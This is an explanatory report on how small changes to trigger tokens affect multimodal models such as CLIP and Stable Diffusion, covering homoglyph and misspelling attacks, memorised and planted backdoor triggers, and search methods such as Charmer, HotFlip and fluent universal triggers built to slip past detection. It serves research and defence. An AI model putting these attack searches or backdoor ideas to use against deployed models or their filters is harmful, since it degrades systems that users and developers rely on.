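# Small changes to trigger tokens in multimodal models: effects on meaning, detection and defence

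## What is a trigger token, and how does a multimodal model read it?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that handles more than one kind of data, most often text and images. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion turn a written prompt into a picture. Image-text encoders such as CLIP score how well a caption fits a picture, and vision-language models answer written questions about a picture. All of them first split the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or characters that the model handles as single units. The model then represents each token as numbers and does all its later calculations on those numbers.

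A trigger token is one whose presence largely decides a model's output. Replacing it produces a different picture, while removing some of the tokens around it makes no noticeable difference. Security researchers mostly use "trigger" for something that an attacker has hidden in a model, but an ordinary noun can also decide a picture, as can a phrase that a model has come to associate with one particular training photograph. Because a person can change a token with a single keystroke, it matters how a model turns typed text into output.

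### From characters to a picture

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion 2.0 the prompt "monkey with hat walking". The model combines a CLIP-family text encoder with a network that removes noise step by step and a decoder that turns the result into pixels.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, describes a text encoder whose tokeniser lower-cases the text and then applies byte pair encoding. Byte pair encoding builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the two neighbouring strings that occur together most often in a body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size (49,152 entries for CLIP). Common words have their own entries, and the tokeniser splits rarer words into pieces. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) gives the example of "flamingos"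 splitting into "flamin" and "gos". The four words of the monkey prompt are common enough that each should get one token, and the tokeniser adds a start marker and an end marker. Radford and colleagues capped the whole sequence at 76 tokens.

Each token then becomes an embedding, a vector or list of numbers that represents it in the model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers that add information from other tokens, so the final vector for "hat" also reflects "monkey with". In CLIP, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. Changing "monkey" therefore alters the vectors of every token after it, including the end marker, while changing "walking" does not affect the vectors of the first three words. Stable Diffusion uses the whole sequence of vectors, not just the end marker's vector, which summarises the text (*The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter*,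 2023).

The picture begins as random noise in a compressed form. At every step the network estimates the noise and removes some of it. The prompt enters through cross-attention, the step by which each region of the forming image draws on the prompt's tokens. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the standard formula:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

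- Q, the queries, has one row for each region of the image. The network computes it from the image as it stands at that step.
- K, the keys, has one row for each token: the token's embedding multiplied by a learned matrix.
- V, the values, also has one row for each token, from a second learned matrix. It holds what the token contributes to the image.
- QKᵀ multiplies every query with every key and so yields one score for each pairing of region and token.
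- d is the length of a query or key vector. Dividing by √d stops long vectors from inflating the scores.
- softmax turns one region's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives the weighted average of the tokens' values.

Suppose that, after the division and ignoring the two markers, one region's scores are 3 for "monkey", 0 for "with", 1 for "hat" and 1 for "walking". Softmax turns these into weights of about 76, 4, 10 and 10 per cent, so the region gets about three quarters of its text information from "monkey". Because the weights have a fixed total, raising one token's weight lowers the others. The embedding goes into both K and V, so replacing a token changes both where the text affects the image and what it contributes there.

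Stable Diffusion is also designed to exaggerate the effect of the text. At each step it estimates the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, write the combined estimate as ε(x, ∅) + s[ε(x, p) − ε(x, ∅)], where ε is the noise estimate, x the noisy image, p the prompt's embedding, ∅ the empty prompt's embedding and s the guidance strength. Tang and colleagues left s at its default of 7.5 and ran 30 steps, so the model multiplied any difference a token made to the noise estimate by 7.5 at each step.

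Cross-attention assigns a weight to every pair of token and image region. Tang and colleagues added up these weights over all layers and steps to draw a heat map for each word. Their maps for nouns overlapped with hand-drawn outlines of the objects by 58.9 to 64.8 per cent (shared area divided by combined area), a respectable result for a method that was not trained to find outlines. The maps are still indirect evidence, and *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns against treating them as object masks.

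A token can also change parts of an image that it doesn't describe. Tang and colleagues held the layout of a scene fixed and changed only the shovel's adjective in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". When they used "wooden", the shed turned wooden, and when they used "metallic", it turned grey. They tested three sentence patterns, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but provides little evidence of how common it is.

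### Text and images in one space

CLIP pairs a text encoder with an image encoder and does not generate images. Radford and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Both encoders output vectors of the same length, and the text vector comes from the end marker. Each training step used 32,768 image-text pairs, which makes about a billion possible pairings. Training raised the cosine similarity (defined below) of the 32,768 true pairings and lowered it for the rest.

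The result is a shared space in which a caption lies near the pictures it fits. A user can classify a photograph by comparing its vector with those of "a photo of a monkey", "a photo of a giraffe" and so on, and picking the nearest. Developers have built CLIP into search tools, image generators and vision-language models. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robustness in Both Domains* that an attack developed against CLIP can transfer to the systems that contain it.

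Suppose someone gives a vision-language model the finished picture and asks "What is the monkey wearing?" The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a design in which an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches, groups the resulting features and projects each group to the length of the language model's text embeddings. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that these vectors then enter the language model's context like any other token embedding. The model attends to the image and question together to produce its answer. Words can thus reach the model either as typed tokens or as pixels of lettering in the picture.

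### The encoders in current image generators

*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces how text encoders have changed. Early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 used CLIP. Later ones used T5, a Google language model trained only on text, and the most recent often use a large language model or a vision-language model. The newer encoders are much bigger. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) lists a CLIP encoder at 354 million parameters, T5-XXL at 4.7 billion, and large language models at 7 to 9 billion.

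The FLUX models show the shift within one family. FLUX.1 ran CLIP and T5 side by side, according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025). Its successor, FLUX.2, couples the image generator to Mistral-3, a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025). *Analysis-by-Proxy* (2026) reports that FLUX.2 uses activations from layers 10, 20 and 30 of the encoder, while the editing version of Qwen-Image uses only the last layer. So two generators with similar encoders may receive different information about the same token.

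Alibaba's Qwen models now serve as encoders in several generators:

- The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) names Qwen2.5-VL, partly because its language and visual spaces are already aligned.
- The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) names the same model but adds a tokeniser that splits anything in quotation marks into single characters. The same word thus gives different tokens with and without the quotation marks.
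- The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) moves to Qwen3-VL and allows prompts of up to about 1,000 tokens.
- The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) uses Qwen3.5-9B with a limit of 4,096.

Encoders from the T5 line are still used, however. Zeng and colleagues compared encoders under the same training set-up, and the T5Gemma family beat a modern CLIP variant and the language and vision-language models they tried. Larger encoders did not reliably do better, and the team chose a 2-billion-parameter T5Gemma for its own generator.

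It is also unclear how much of a large encoder's output the image network uses. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) tested embeddings that carried only each word's meaning and position, with no information about the rest of the prompt. The images were about as good and as faithful to the prompt as those made with full embeddings. If this holds widely, the image depends more on how the tokeniser splits a word, and whether the encoder can recombine the pieces, than on how well the encoder represents whole sentences.

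Many current generators have also dropped the separate cross-attention layers and put text and image tokens into one sequence, where each can attend to the other. Image regions still draw on the prompt by the same formula, but the text vectors now also change in response to the image. Tang and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues studied models of the Stable Diffusion type, with CLIP and separate cross-attention. Their findings are a reasonable first guess about newer designs, but still need to be tested on them.

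### Influential words, planted triggers and memorised triggers

The most common kind of trigger token is a word that strongly influences the output. In one demonstration, *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* kept the starting noise the same and replaced "flamingo" with "pizza", which changed the picture completely. Replacing "small" with "big" shifted some colours but kept the structure, and "fluffy" had almost no measured relevance in many of the images. *Follow the Flow* (2025) tested this uneven influence on a larger scale by removing the tokens it classed as non-representative. Of the images that had matched their prompts, 98 per cent still did, and the overall failure rate fell from 16.5 to 13 per cent.

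A planted trigger is a token or phrase that an attacker has tied to a chosen output by altering the training data or the model's weights. This hidden link is called a backdoor. For example, someone could publish a model that draws a red balloon whenever the nonsense word "brindlewop" appears in the prompt and behaves normally otherwise. People who download the model are unlikely to discover the word by chance. The trigger doesn't have to be a fixed string. Chen and colleagues tied theirs to a combination of subject, action, object and scene, so that differently worded prompts with the same meaning would activate it.

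A memorised trigger makes a model reproduce a training image even when there is no attacker. Wen and colleagues report that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, banned prompts containing "Afghan" because they led to images close to a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl. The ban did not stop the model from recreating those images. Wen and colleagues also explain that changing the starting noise normally changes the picture, but a memorised prompt produces the same image whatever the noise.

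A word that makes the same object appear in every picture may be a backdoor, a memorised caption, or the name of the prompt's subject. These cases differ in how the model learned to link the word to the object, which a user cannot observe. Detecting planted triggers therefore requires a signal that ordinary nouns do not also produce.

### What the person, the model and the detector each receive

A person reads the shapes of the characters and what the text means, while the model works from character codes and tokens. A detector, a program that flags altered or triggered inputs, may inspect the typed text, the embeddings, the attention weights or the generated image. A small change to a token can therefore be obvious to one of the three and invisible to another.

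A person may see a prompt differently from how a model processes it. CLIP's tokeniser converts text to lower case, which removes the difference between "Monkey" and "monkey". Homoglyphs are characters that look alike to a person but have different computer codes, so the tokeniser receives them as different characters. The encoder's token limit can also cut off the end of a prompt that a person would read in full. Vision-language models can take in lettering inside pictures, which a filter on typed text never receives.

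Some systems now rewrite the prompt before generating an image. In MOSS-Image, GPT-6 turns the user's request into a detailed specification, so the image generator processes text the user never typed. This step might correct a misspelling or expand it into a whole scene. Experiments that feed prompts directly into the image generator skip the rewriting, so they cannot be used to determine which happens.

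A change to a trigger token helps an attacker if it alters the model's output without a person or a detector finding anything odd. A larger change gives the attacker more ways to alter the output, but it is also easier for a person to notice and may destroy the meaning the attacker wanted to keep.

### The basic measures

| Measure | Definition | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | The least number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another | "hat" to "cat" is 1 |
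| Cosine similarity | u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v | 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions |
| CLIPScore | The cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a text, usually rescaled | Higher means a closer fit, as CLIP measures it |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | The gap between generated and real images in the mean and spread of features that an image-recognition network extracts | Lower means that the two sets look more alike |
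| Attack success rate | The share of attempts in which the attacker's chosen output appears | Depends on who or what judges the output |
| Detection rate | The share of triggered or altered inputs that a detector flags | Means little without the false-alarm rate |
| False-alarm rate | The share of ordinary inputs that a detector flags | Lower is better for honest users |

Edit distance is the usual way to limit how much an attacker may change, but it doesn't measure changes in meaning. "Monkey with cat walking" is one replacement away from the original prompt, "Monkey with hat walking", but describes a different scene, while "A walking monkey in a hat" is many edits away and means nearly the same thing.

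If researchers calculate CLIPScore against the altered text, the score also depends on how CLIP processes the alteration, and the generator being tested may contain the same encoder. Scoring against the original text avoids this problem. FID doesn't take the prompt into account, so a model can get a good FID value for good-looking pictures of the wrong thing.

Detection rates can be compared only at the same false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, Wen and colleagues' method flagged 76 per cent of memorised prompts after the first step of a single generation. Even at that rate, false alarms can outnumber real detections if triggers are rare. If 10 prompts in 10,000 contain a trigger, a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms and catches at most 10 real cases.

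## Why can one changed character alter the output?

A tokeniser matches strings of characters without correcting spelling, so a misspelt word such as "beautful" can reach the text encoder as different tokens, even though a person would know which word was meant. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* that a changed character can make a model process several unrelated embeddings instead of the original one.

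### From a misspelling to a different picture

Byte pair encoding starts from single characters and applies its learned merges in order. Here is a made-up list of eight merges, far shorter than a real one:

1. e + a → ea
2. b + ea → bea
3. u + t → ut
4. bea + ut → beaut
5. f + u → fu
6. fu + l → ful
7. i + ful → iful
8. beaut + iful → beautiful

"Beautiful" goes through all eight merges and ends up as one token. "Beautful" goes through only the first six and ends up as two tokens, "beaut" and "ful", because merge 7 needs an "i" and merge 8 needs the result of merge 7. CLIP's list has tens of thousands of merges and may split the word at different points, but a missing letter can prevent a merge in the same way.

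The encoder now looks up the vectors for "beaut" and "ful" instead of the one for "beautiful". In training, "ful" came at the end of words like "hopeful" and "colourful", so its vector carries little information about beauty. The encoder's layers may still combine the two pieces into something close to the original meaning. This is more likely if the misspelling was common in the training captions, which would explain why many typos do no harm.

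If the layers don't recover the meaning, the error spreads to later tokens in CLIP and affects the image through cross-attention and guidance. The extra token also shifts every later token by one position.

Some edits replace one familiar token with another. If "hat" becomes "cat", the encoder works normally, but the picture shows the wrong object.

### Lookalike letters from other scripts

In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced single letters in prompts with homoglyphs, characters that a person can hardly tell from the originals. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A, for example, look identical, but Unicode, the standard for character codes, gives them the separate codes 0041, 0391 and 0410.

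The team mostly altered articles and prepositions, which don't name anything in the picture. DALL-E 2 drew cities in various architectural styles when the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" was all in Latin letters. With a Greek "A", it drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of the pictures looked like Athens. "A photo of a flag" tended to produce US flags, but a Greek "A" led to Greek flags and a Cyrillic one to flags from many European countries. In pictures of people, the swapped letters led to stereotyped facial features, clothing and jewellery. Stable Diffusion behaved similarly, though sometimes less clearly.

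Homoglyphs in the subject's name removed the subject from the image. When the prompt "Big Ben in the rain" contained a Cyrillic "B", DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without the tower. Removing New York required altering both words of its name. This fits the mechanism above, because a homoglyph in "Ben" changes the subject's tokens, whereas one in "of" leaves them intact.

To measure the cultural shift, the team wrote 30 prompts with a gap in each, such as "A small # town". They generated images with the gap closed and with a homoglyph in it, using the same starting noise. A separate CLIP model then compared each image with a prompt that named the expected culture, such as "A small Greek town". The measure, Relative Bias, is the average proportional rise in similarity:

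(1/N) Σ [S(x̃ᵢ, zᵢ) − S(xᵢ, zᵢ)] / S(xᵢ, zᵢ)

S is cosine similarity, xᵢ is the image without the homoglyph, x̃ᵢ is the image with it, zᵢ is the prompt that names the culture, and N is the number of comparisons. If the similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the Relative Bias is 25 per cent.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Greek letter mainly affected buildings, while the Korean and African letters had a strong effect on people. The Arabic letter affected every subject, and the Cyrillic letter had a weaker effect overall. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, most of the effects were smaller, but the Korean letter's effect seemed stronger. Long prompts and explicit details such as hair colour could weaken or hide the shift.

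These measurements come from prompts with an extra character standing on its own, such as "A small o town", where a person might well notice the stray "o". The only evidence for the hidden swap inside a word like "of" is example pictures, but the team showed all four DALL-E 2 images for each prompt instead of picking the best one.

### Tracing the shift to the text encoder

Struppek and colleagues suspected that the shift came from the CLIP text encoder, which both generators use. They subtracted the embedding of the Latin "o" from that of a lookalike and added the difference to the embedding of "A man sitting at a table". The pictures shifted towards the culture of the lookalike's script, even though the prompt contained only Latin letters. This is good evidence for their suspicion, because the experiment changed only the encoder's output.

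They also ran a word embedding association test, which checks whether two sets of words lie closer to different sets of characters. For each word w, the test calculates

s(w) = mean similarity to Latin letters − mean similarity to letters of the other script.

The effect size d is the average s of Western words such as "American" and "Berlin" minus the average s of words such as "Greece" and "Athens", divided by the standard deviation of s over all the words. A d of 0 means no association. A large positive d means each set of words lies closer to its own script.

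| Script | d for CLIP | d for a multilingual CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | −0.46 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | −0.24 |
| Korean | 1.61 | −0.23 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.40 |

All five associations were statistically significant for CLIP, and none were for the multilingual encoder, which was trained on a hundred languages. A likely explanation is that Greek letters in mostly English training data appear mainly in captions about Greek things, so the encoder learns to associate the letters themselves with Greece. An encoder trained on plenty of Greek text would be less likely to learn that association. But the multilingual result comes from short word lists, and the team did not show that images made with that encoder would stay the same.

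### Homoglyph unlearning

If the encoder is at fault, developers can repair it and leave the image network alone. Struppek and colleagues started with two copies of the CLIP encoder, kept one fixed and trained the other to minimise

L = mean[−S(E(z), E′(z))] + Σₕ mean[−S(E(z′), E′(z′ ⊕ h))]

E is the fixed encoder and E′ is the one being trained. The prompts z and z′ are ordinary English, h is a homoglyph, and z′ ⊕ h is z′ with one Latin letter replaced by h. The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary prompts where they were. The second moves the embedding of each altered prompt towards the fixed encoder's embedding of the unaltered prompt. The team adapted this procedure from a method for planting triggers in text encoders.

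Training took only 500 steps. Each step used 128 ordinary prompts, plus 128 prompts for each of five homoglyphs of the letter "o", with one letter swapped for the homoglyph. Afterwards, almost all of the Relative Bias was gone, leaving small effects such as those of the African letter. FID went from 17.05 to 17.22, so image quality hardly changed. The repaired encoder can replace the original in other systems that use it because the embeddings of ordinary prompts stay close to their old values.

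The main limitation is that the team trained and tested on the same five homoglyphs, and Unicode has many more. They also suggest a simpler fix, a filter that blocks foreign characters or converts them to Latin ones, but this would stop people from writing names and places in their own script.

### Misspellings chosen to do damage

Homoglyphs rarely get into a prompt by accident, whereas misspellings do so all the time. Gao and colleagues took Stable Diffusion and looked for errors that a person could plausibly make and that would also spoil the picture. They used three sets of rules, shown here on "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky":

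- **Typos:** delete, insert, replace, swap or repeat a character, add a space, or change the case ("rde", "skky").
- **Lookalikes:** replace a character with a similar one ("rêd", "0n").
- **Sound-alikes:** respell a word so that it sounds the same ("read" for "red", "SKY" for "sky").

The search removed each word in turn to find which ones influenced the images most. It then tried five random edits on the most influential word, kept the one that changed the images most, and repeated this with the next word until the change was large enough or it reached a step limit. It needed only the generated images, not access to the model's inner workings.

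The team ran this on 100 prompts from each of four collections, with prompts averaging about ten words. The ranges below cover the four collections' averages. CLIPScore here is the cosine similarity between the images and the original prompt, multiplied by 100. It was between 25 and 29 before the edits.

| Rule | Edit distance | Fall in CLIPScore | Attack success rate, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
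| Typos | 2.1–3.0 | 4.4–6.5 | 77–84% |
| Lookalikes | 1.8–2.4 | 4.5–6.5 | 77–85% |
| Sound-alikes | 5.0–5.9 | 4.9–6.3 | 76–86% |

Under a different stopping rule, the search made fewer than two character edits per prompt on average for typos and lookalikes, and people still judged 73 to 84 per cent of those attacks successful. Edit distance makes sound-alikes look harder to exploit than they are. Changing "sky" to "SKY" counts as three replacements but makes no difference to CLIP, which lower-cases the text.

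The success rates should be read with caution. Three people rated how well the images generated before and after the edits matched the original prompt. An attack succeeded if the rating fell by more than one point, and the team left out prompts whose rating rose by more than one point. This exclusion raises the success rate. If 70 prompts out of 100 get worse and 10 get better, the rate is 70 out of 90, or 78 per cent, rather than 70 per cent. The comparison also had no control group. Image generators vary from run to run, so a second batch from the unaltered prompt would sometimes receive a lower rating too.

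Gao and colleagues also asked whether the damage came from the encoder alone. In one version of their search they tried only to move the text embedding, while in another they tried to spoil the images and keep the text embedding close to the original. For typos in one collection, image fit fell by 0.21 points for each point of text similarity lost in the first version, and by 0.46 points in the second. A typo can only affect the image through the encoder, so this result is consistent with the homoglyph study. It suggests that the direction an embedding moves matters as well as the distance.

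### How often do ordinary typos matter?

An attacker tries many typos and picks the most damaging one, so the attack's success rate is a poor estimate of how often an accidental typo spoils the picture. Suppose that one word determines the picture and makes up a tenth of the prompt's characters, and that a random edit to this word spoils the picture one time in five. A random typo anywhere in the prompt then spoils the picture 2 per cent of the time. A search that tries five independent edits to the key word finds a damaging one 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

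These numbers are invented, but the results of Gao and colleagues show a similar pattern. When fewer than half of the words were altered, CLIPScore fell more than twice as fast under their better searches as under random typos and lookalike characters. On one collection, random edits to every word did less damage than the searches. When the team picked the important words by hand and edited them at random, many of the pictures were still correct.

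Benchmarks imitate natural errors by limiting which edits are allowed. Some earlier work on text models, described by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, replaced letters only with their neighbours on an English keyboard. Other work did not change short words or the first and last letters of any word.

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, applied everyday changes to 190 video-search queries. Their edits included keyboard errors, swapped characters, punctuation and case, and also rewordings such as synonyms and keyword-only queries. Seven CLIP variants ranked about a million video frames for each original and each altered query. Tran and Rossetto then calculated two measures:

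- **Instability** is 1 minus the overlap between the two rankings, with more weight on the top results. Higher values mean that the rankings differ more.
- **Brittleness** is log(instability × D / d), where d is the cosine distance between the original and altered query and D is the average distance between different queries. It is high when a small movement of the embedding changes the ranking a lot.

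Typos, punctuation and case changed the rankings less than rewording did, but adding a full stop to the end of a query still changed the results. Brittleness put the edits in the opposite order, with the trivial ones at the top.

Tran and Rossetto read this as an overreaction to surface noise. They may be right, but part of the effect could be arithmetic, because dividing by d inflates the index when a trivial edit makes d close to zero. A million frames will also include many near-ties, which a tiny movement can reorder. Neither measure shows whether the new results are worse, since swapping two equally good frames counts as instability.

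Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured accuracy directly, but with chosen edits, by searching for the image that belonged to each of 1,000 captions. A standard CLIP model ranked the right image first for 49.1 per cent of the original captions, 37.3 per cent after one chosen character edit and 30.7 per cent after two. The largest CLIP model tested fell from 60.6 per cent to 37.5 per cent after two edits, so a larger encoder of the same kind did not prevent the drop.

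### Do newer encoders cope better?

The experiments on homoglyphs and chosen misspellings used generators from 2022, but many current generators use T5 or a large language model as their encoder. These encoders are plausibly better at recognising the intended word when its characters have been altered, because they learned from much more text than CLIP did, including many misspellings.

The most direct evidence comes from Tran and Rossetto, who tested a CLIP variant that uses Meta's language model Llama-3-8B as its text encoder. This variant and a CLIP model trained to resist character changes were among the most stable on typos and punctuation, though the Llama variant still reacted to small edits. It also tolerated paraphrases better than the standard variants, but did poorly when the query was cut down to keywords. Its image encoder and training also differ from those of the other variants,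 so the language model may not be the only reason for its stability.

There is less evidence for T5. *oboro* (2025), a paper about an image generator trained on limited data, states that Stable Diffusion 3 combines CLIP with T5, and that T5 handles syntax and spelling. This explains why developers add T5, but it partly concerns drawing legible words inside a picture, a different skill from understanding a misspelt prompt. Martirosyan and Karmanov (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding–Level Augmentation*, gave Stable Diffusion 3 the prompt "An image of dog in black" and then "An image of dg in blak". The second picture was very different. So T5 does not guarantee a correct reading, but this is a single pair of pictures, and the typos were in both of the words that mattered.

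*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) compares several image generators' CLIPScores before and after changes to the prompt's wording. This comparison can show which generator's scores change least, but not whether the text encoder is the reason, because the generators also differ in their image networks and training data.

Language-model encoders probably handle ordinary typos better than CLIP does, but how much better is uncertain. A fair test would train the same image network with each encoder and give the resulting models the same misspelt prompts. It would also need to search for misleading edits separately for each encoder, because an edit chosen to mislead CLIP may be harmless to T5, and vice versa. Vision-language models need their own test with misspelt questions, since they can use the picture to interpret a garbled word.

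## How are effective changes found?

Most random typos do little harm, so an attacker who can change only a few characters has to find the harmful edits. Researchers treat this as an optimisation problem. They score each altered text and search for the highest score within a fixed limit on the changes.

### The attack objective

Let T be the original text, T′ an altered version, d(T, T′) the edit distance between them and E the text encoder. The perturbation budget k is the largest edit distance that the attack may use. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attack CLIP with an untargeted objective, which asks only for a large change:

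maximise ‖E(T′) − E(T)‖² over all T′ with d(T, T′) ≤ k

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the search looks for the text whose embedding lies furthest from the original's. A targeted objective rewards closeness to the embedding of a chosen text Z instead:

maximise cos(E(T′), E(Z)) over the same T′

If T is "a photo of a cat" and Z is "a photo of a car", replacing one character turns T into Z. If Z is "a photo of a giraffe", no single-character edit can do this, and the embedding of the best T′ may still be much closer to T's than to Z's.

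Either objective can also be based on the model's output, for example on how well the generated picture fits T or Z. Scoring an embedding takes one run of the text encoder, but scoring an output requires generating a whole picture or video. Many searches add a semantic constraint, a rule that excludes changes judged to alter the meaning.

The number of candidates is large even for one edit. With a 40-character caption and an alphabet of 96 characters, there are:

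- **3,800 replacements:** each of the 40 characters can become any of 95 others.
- **3,936 insertions:** each of the 96 characters can go into any of 41 gaps, counting both ends.
- **40 deletions.**

That makes 7,776 candidates. Fewer than 80 are duplicates, which occur because adding an "e" before or after an existing "e" gives the same text. Two edits give roughly 7,776²/2, or 30 million texts. At one second per picture, a generator would need almost a year to try them all.

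### Charmer: positions first, characters second

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, cut the search down with a method called Charmer. It treats the 40 characters and the 41 gaps as 81 positions where an edit could go, and works in two stages:

1. Put a space in each position in turn and record the score. If the position already holds a space, remove it. This takes 81 evaluations.
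2. Keep the 20 positions with the highest scores and try all 96 characters in each. This takes 1,920 evaluations.

The total is 2,001 evaluations, about a quarter of the full list. The published algorithm also tries a deletion at each of the 20 positions, which adds 20 evaluations. Charmer then keeps the best text and repeats both stages for the next edit, so two edits take about 4,000 evaluations instead of 30 million.

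The team chose 20 positions based on attacks on BERT, a language model they used to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Using more than 20 positions raised the success rate only slightly, while the running time kept growing. Picking positions at random worked much worse.

Charmer can miss good edits. A position may seem unimportant when it holds a space but matter when it holds another character. Because Charmer keeps only the best first edit, it can also miss pairs of edits that work only together. These limitations had little effect on its results against text classifiers. With a budget of 10 edits, Charmer changed BERT's classification of every film review that BERT had classified correctly, using 1.5 edits on average. On longer news texts, with a budget of 20, it succeeded on 98.5 per cent and used an average of 3.7 edits. A faster version that keeps only one position succeeded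 on 95.9 per cent of the news texts but needed an average of 4.9 edits. The faster version also changed 95.5 per cent of the film-review classifications made by Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

Making a classifier switch between two labels is easier than making an image generator produce a particular picture, so these rates don't carry over to image generators. The closest multimodal evidence is later work on CLIP by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. When they used CLIP to sort news texts by topic, a one-character change found with Charmer lowered its accuracy to 44.5 per cent. They also built a faster search for training robust encoders.

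### The gradient as a guide

Charmer has to run the model once for every candidate. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker who has the model's weights can estimate the effect of all the replacements at once.

Their method represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for each character of the alphabet, in which the current character's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing a with b at position i moves the 1 from one entry to another. If J is the model's error, the estimated rise in J is

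∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a)

Each term is a gradient, which measures how fast J would rise if that entry grew slightly. Suppose the gradients for the last letter of "cat" are 0.2 for "t", 0.5 for "p" and 0.9 for "r". The estimated rise is 0.3 for "cap" and 0.7 for "car", so HotFlip would select "car". One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give these estimates for all 3,800 replacements in the 40-character caption.

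The estimate can be badly wrong, because a gradient is reliable only for tiny steps and text can't be changed from "cat" to "car" in tiny steps. Suppose the error along the path between them is 3x − 4x², where x goes from 0 to 1. The slope at the start is 3, which predicts a rise of 3, but at the end the error has fallen by 1. Attackers therefore use the gradient to shortlist texts, and either run the model on them or recalculate the gradient after each edit.

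HotFlip recalculates and also uses beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at each step instead of only the best one. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorted news texts into four topics, keeping 10 texts at each step and changing at most 10 per cent of the characters. HotFlip fooled the classifier more than 90 per cent of the time, even when they counted only wrong answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label of a story about a South African township from "World" to "Sci/Tech".

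After "local" was changed to "loral", the model's vector for the edited word was most similar to those for "moral", "Moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest matches. Fooling a model by swapping whole words was harder. Under strict semantic constraints, one or two swaps fooled a film-review classifier on only 2 per cent of the sentences it had classified correctly.

*White-to-Black* (2019) points out that HotFlip starts from scratch on each text, and uses HotFlip's results to train a second model that produces such edits directly. HotFlip was also designed for a classifier that processes single characters. CLIP's tokeniser may split a changed word into different tokens, so there is no simple gradient for changing a single letter. An attacker can still calculate gradients for swapping whole tokens, but the resulting text may be split into different tokens when someone types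 it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried a gradient-based alternative to Charmer and got worse results.

### One phrase that works on many inputs

The searches so far start again for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen answer when added to any input from a dataset. The objective averages over the inputs:

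minimise the mean of L(f(t ⊕ x), y) over all inputs x

Here t is the trigger, ⊕ joins two texts, f is the model, y is the attacker's chosen answer and L is the model's error measured against y. The attacker finds these universal triggers by searching for a weakness that ordinary training left in the model, rather than planting them by altering the model.

Wallace and colleagues used gradients to choose the tokens. In one test, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another. Its accuracy on pairs where the sentence did follow fell from 89.94 to 0.55 per cent. One word was enough for classifiers, and four for a model that writes text.

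The triggers tend to look odd. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) cites "zoning tapping fiennes" as an example from the earlier work and notes that simple rules can detect such strings. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, therefore added a second term to the objective:

L(t) = L_adv(t) + α L_sem(t)

L_adv is low when the model gives wrong answers, and α sets how much the naturalness of the trigger counts. For a trigger of n tokens,

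L_sem(t) = −[F(t₂ | t₁) + F(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + … + F(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)] / (n − 1)

F is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The first token has nothing before it, so it gets no score. If the second and third tokens of a trigger have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, L_sem is −0.2. A random string would have an L_sem close to 0, which is worse because the search minimises L. Setting α to 0 gives AToP, an earlier attack without the naturalness term. Xu and Wang report that LinkPrompt gave higher success rates and more natural triggers than AToP.

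The formula is a loose measure of naturalness. It averages the token probabilities, so one very predictable token can make up for a very unlikely one. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 average 0.45, which is higher than the average of 0.4 and 0.4. It also scores the trigger on its own, so a fluent phrase can still look out of place in the surrounding text. Xu and Wang did not try to make the trigger fit that text because the same trigger has to go with every input. They worked with text-only models, so their results don't show how well such phrases steer image generators.

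### Changing the picture and the text together

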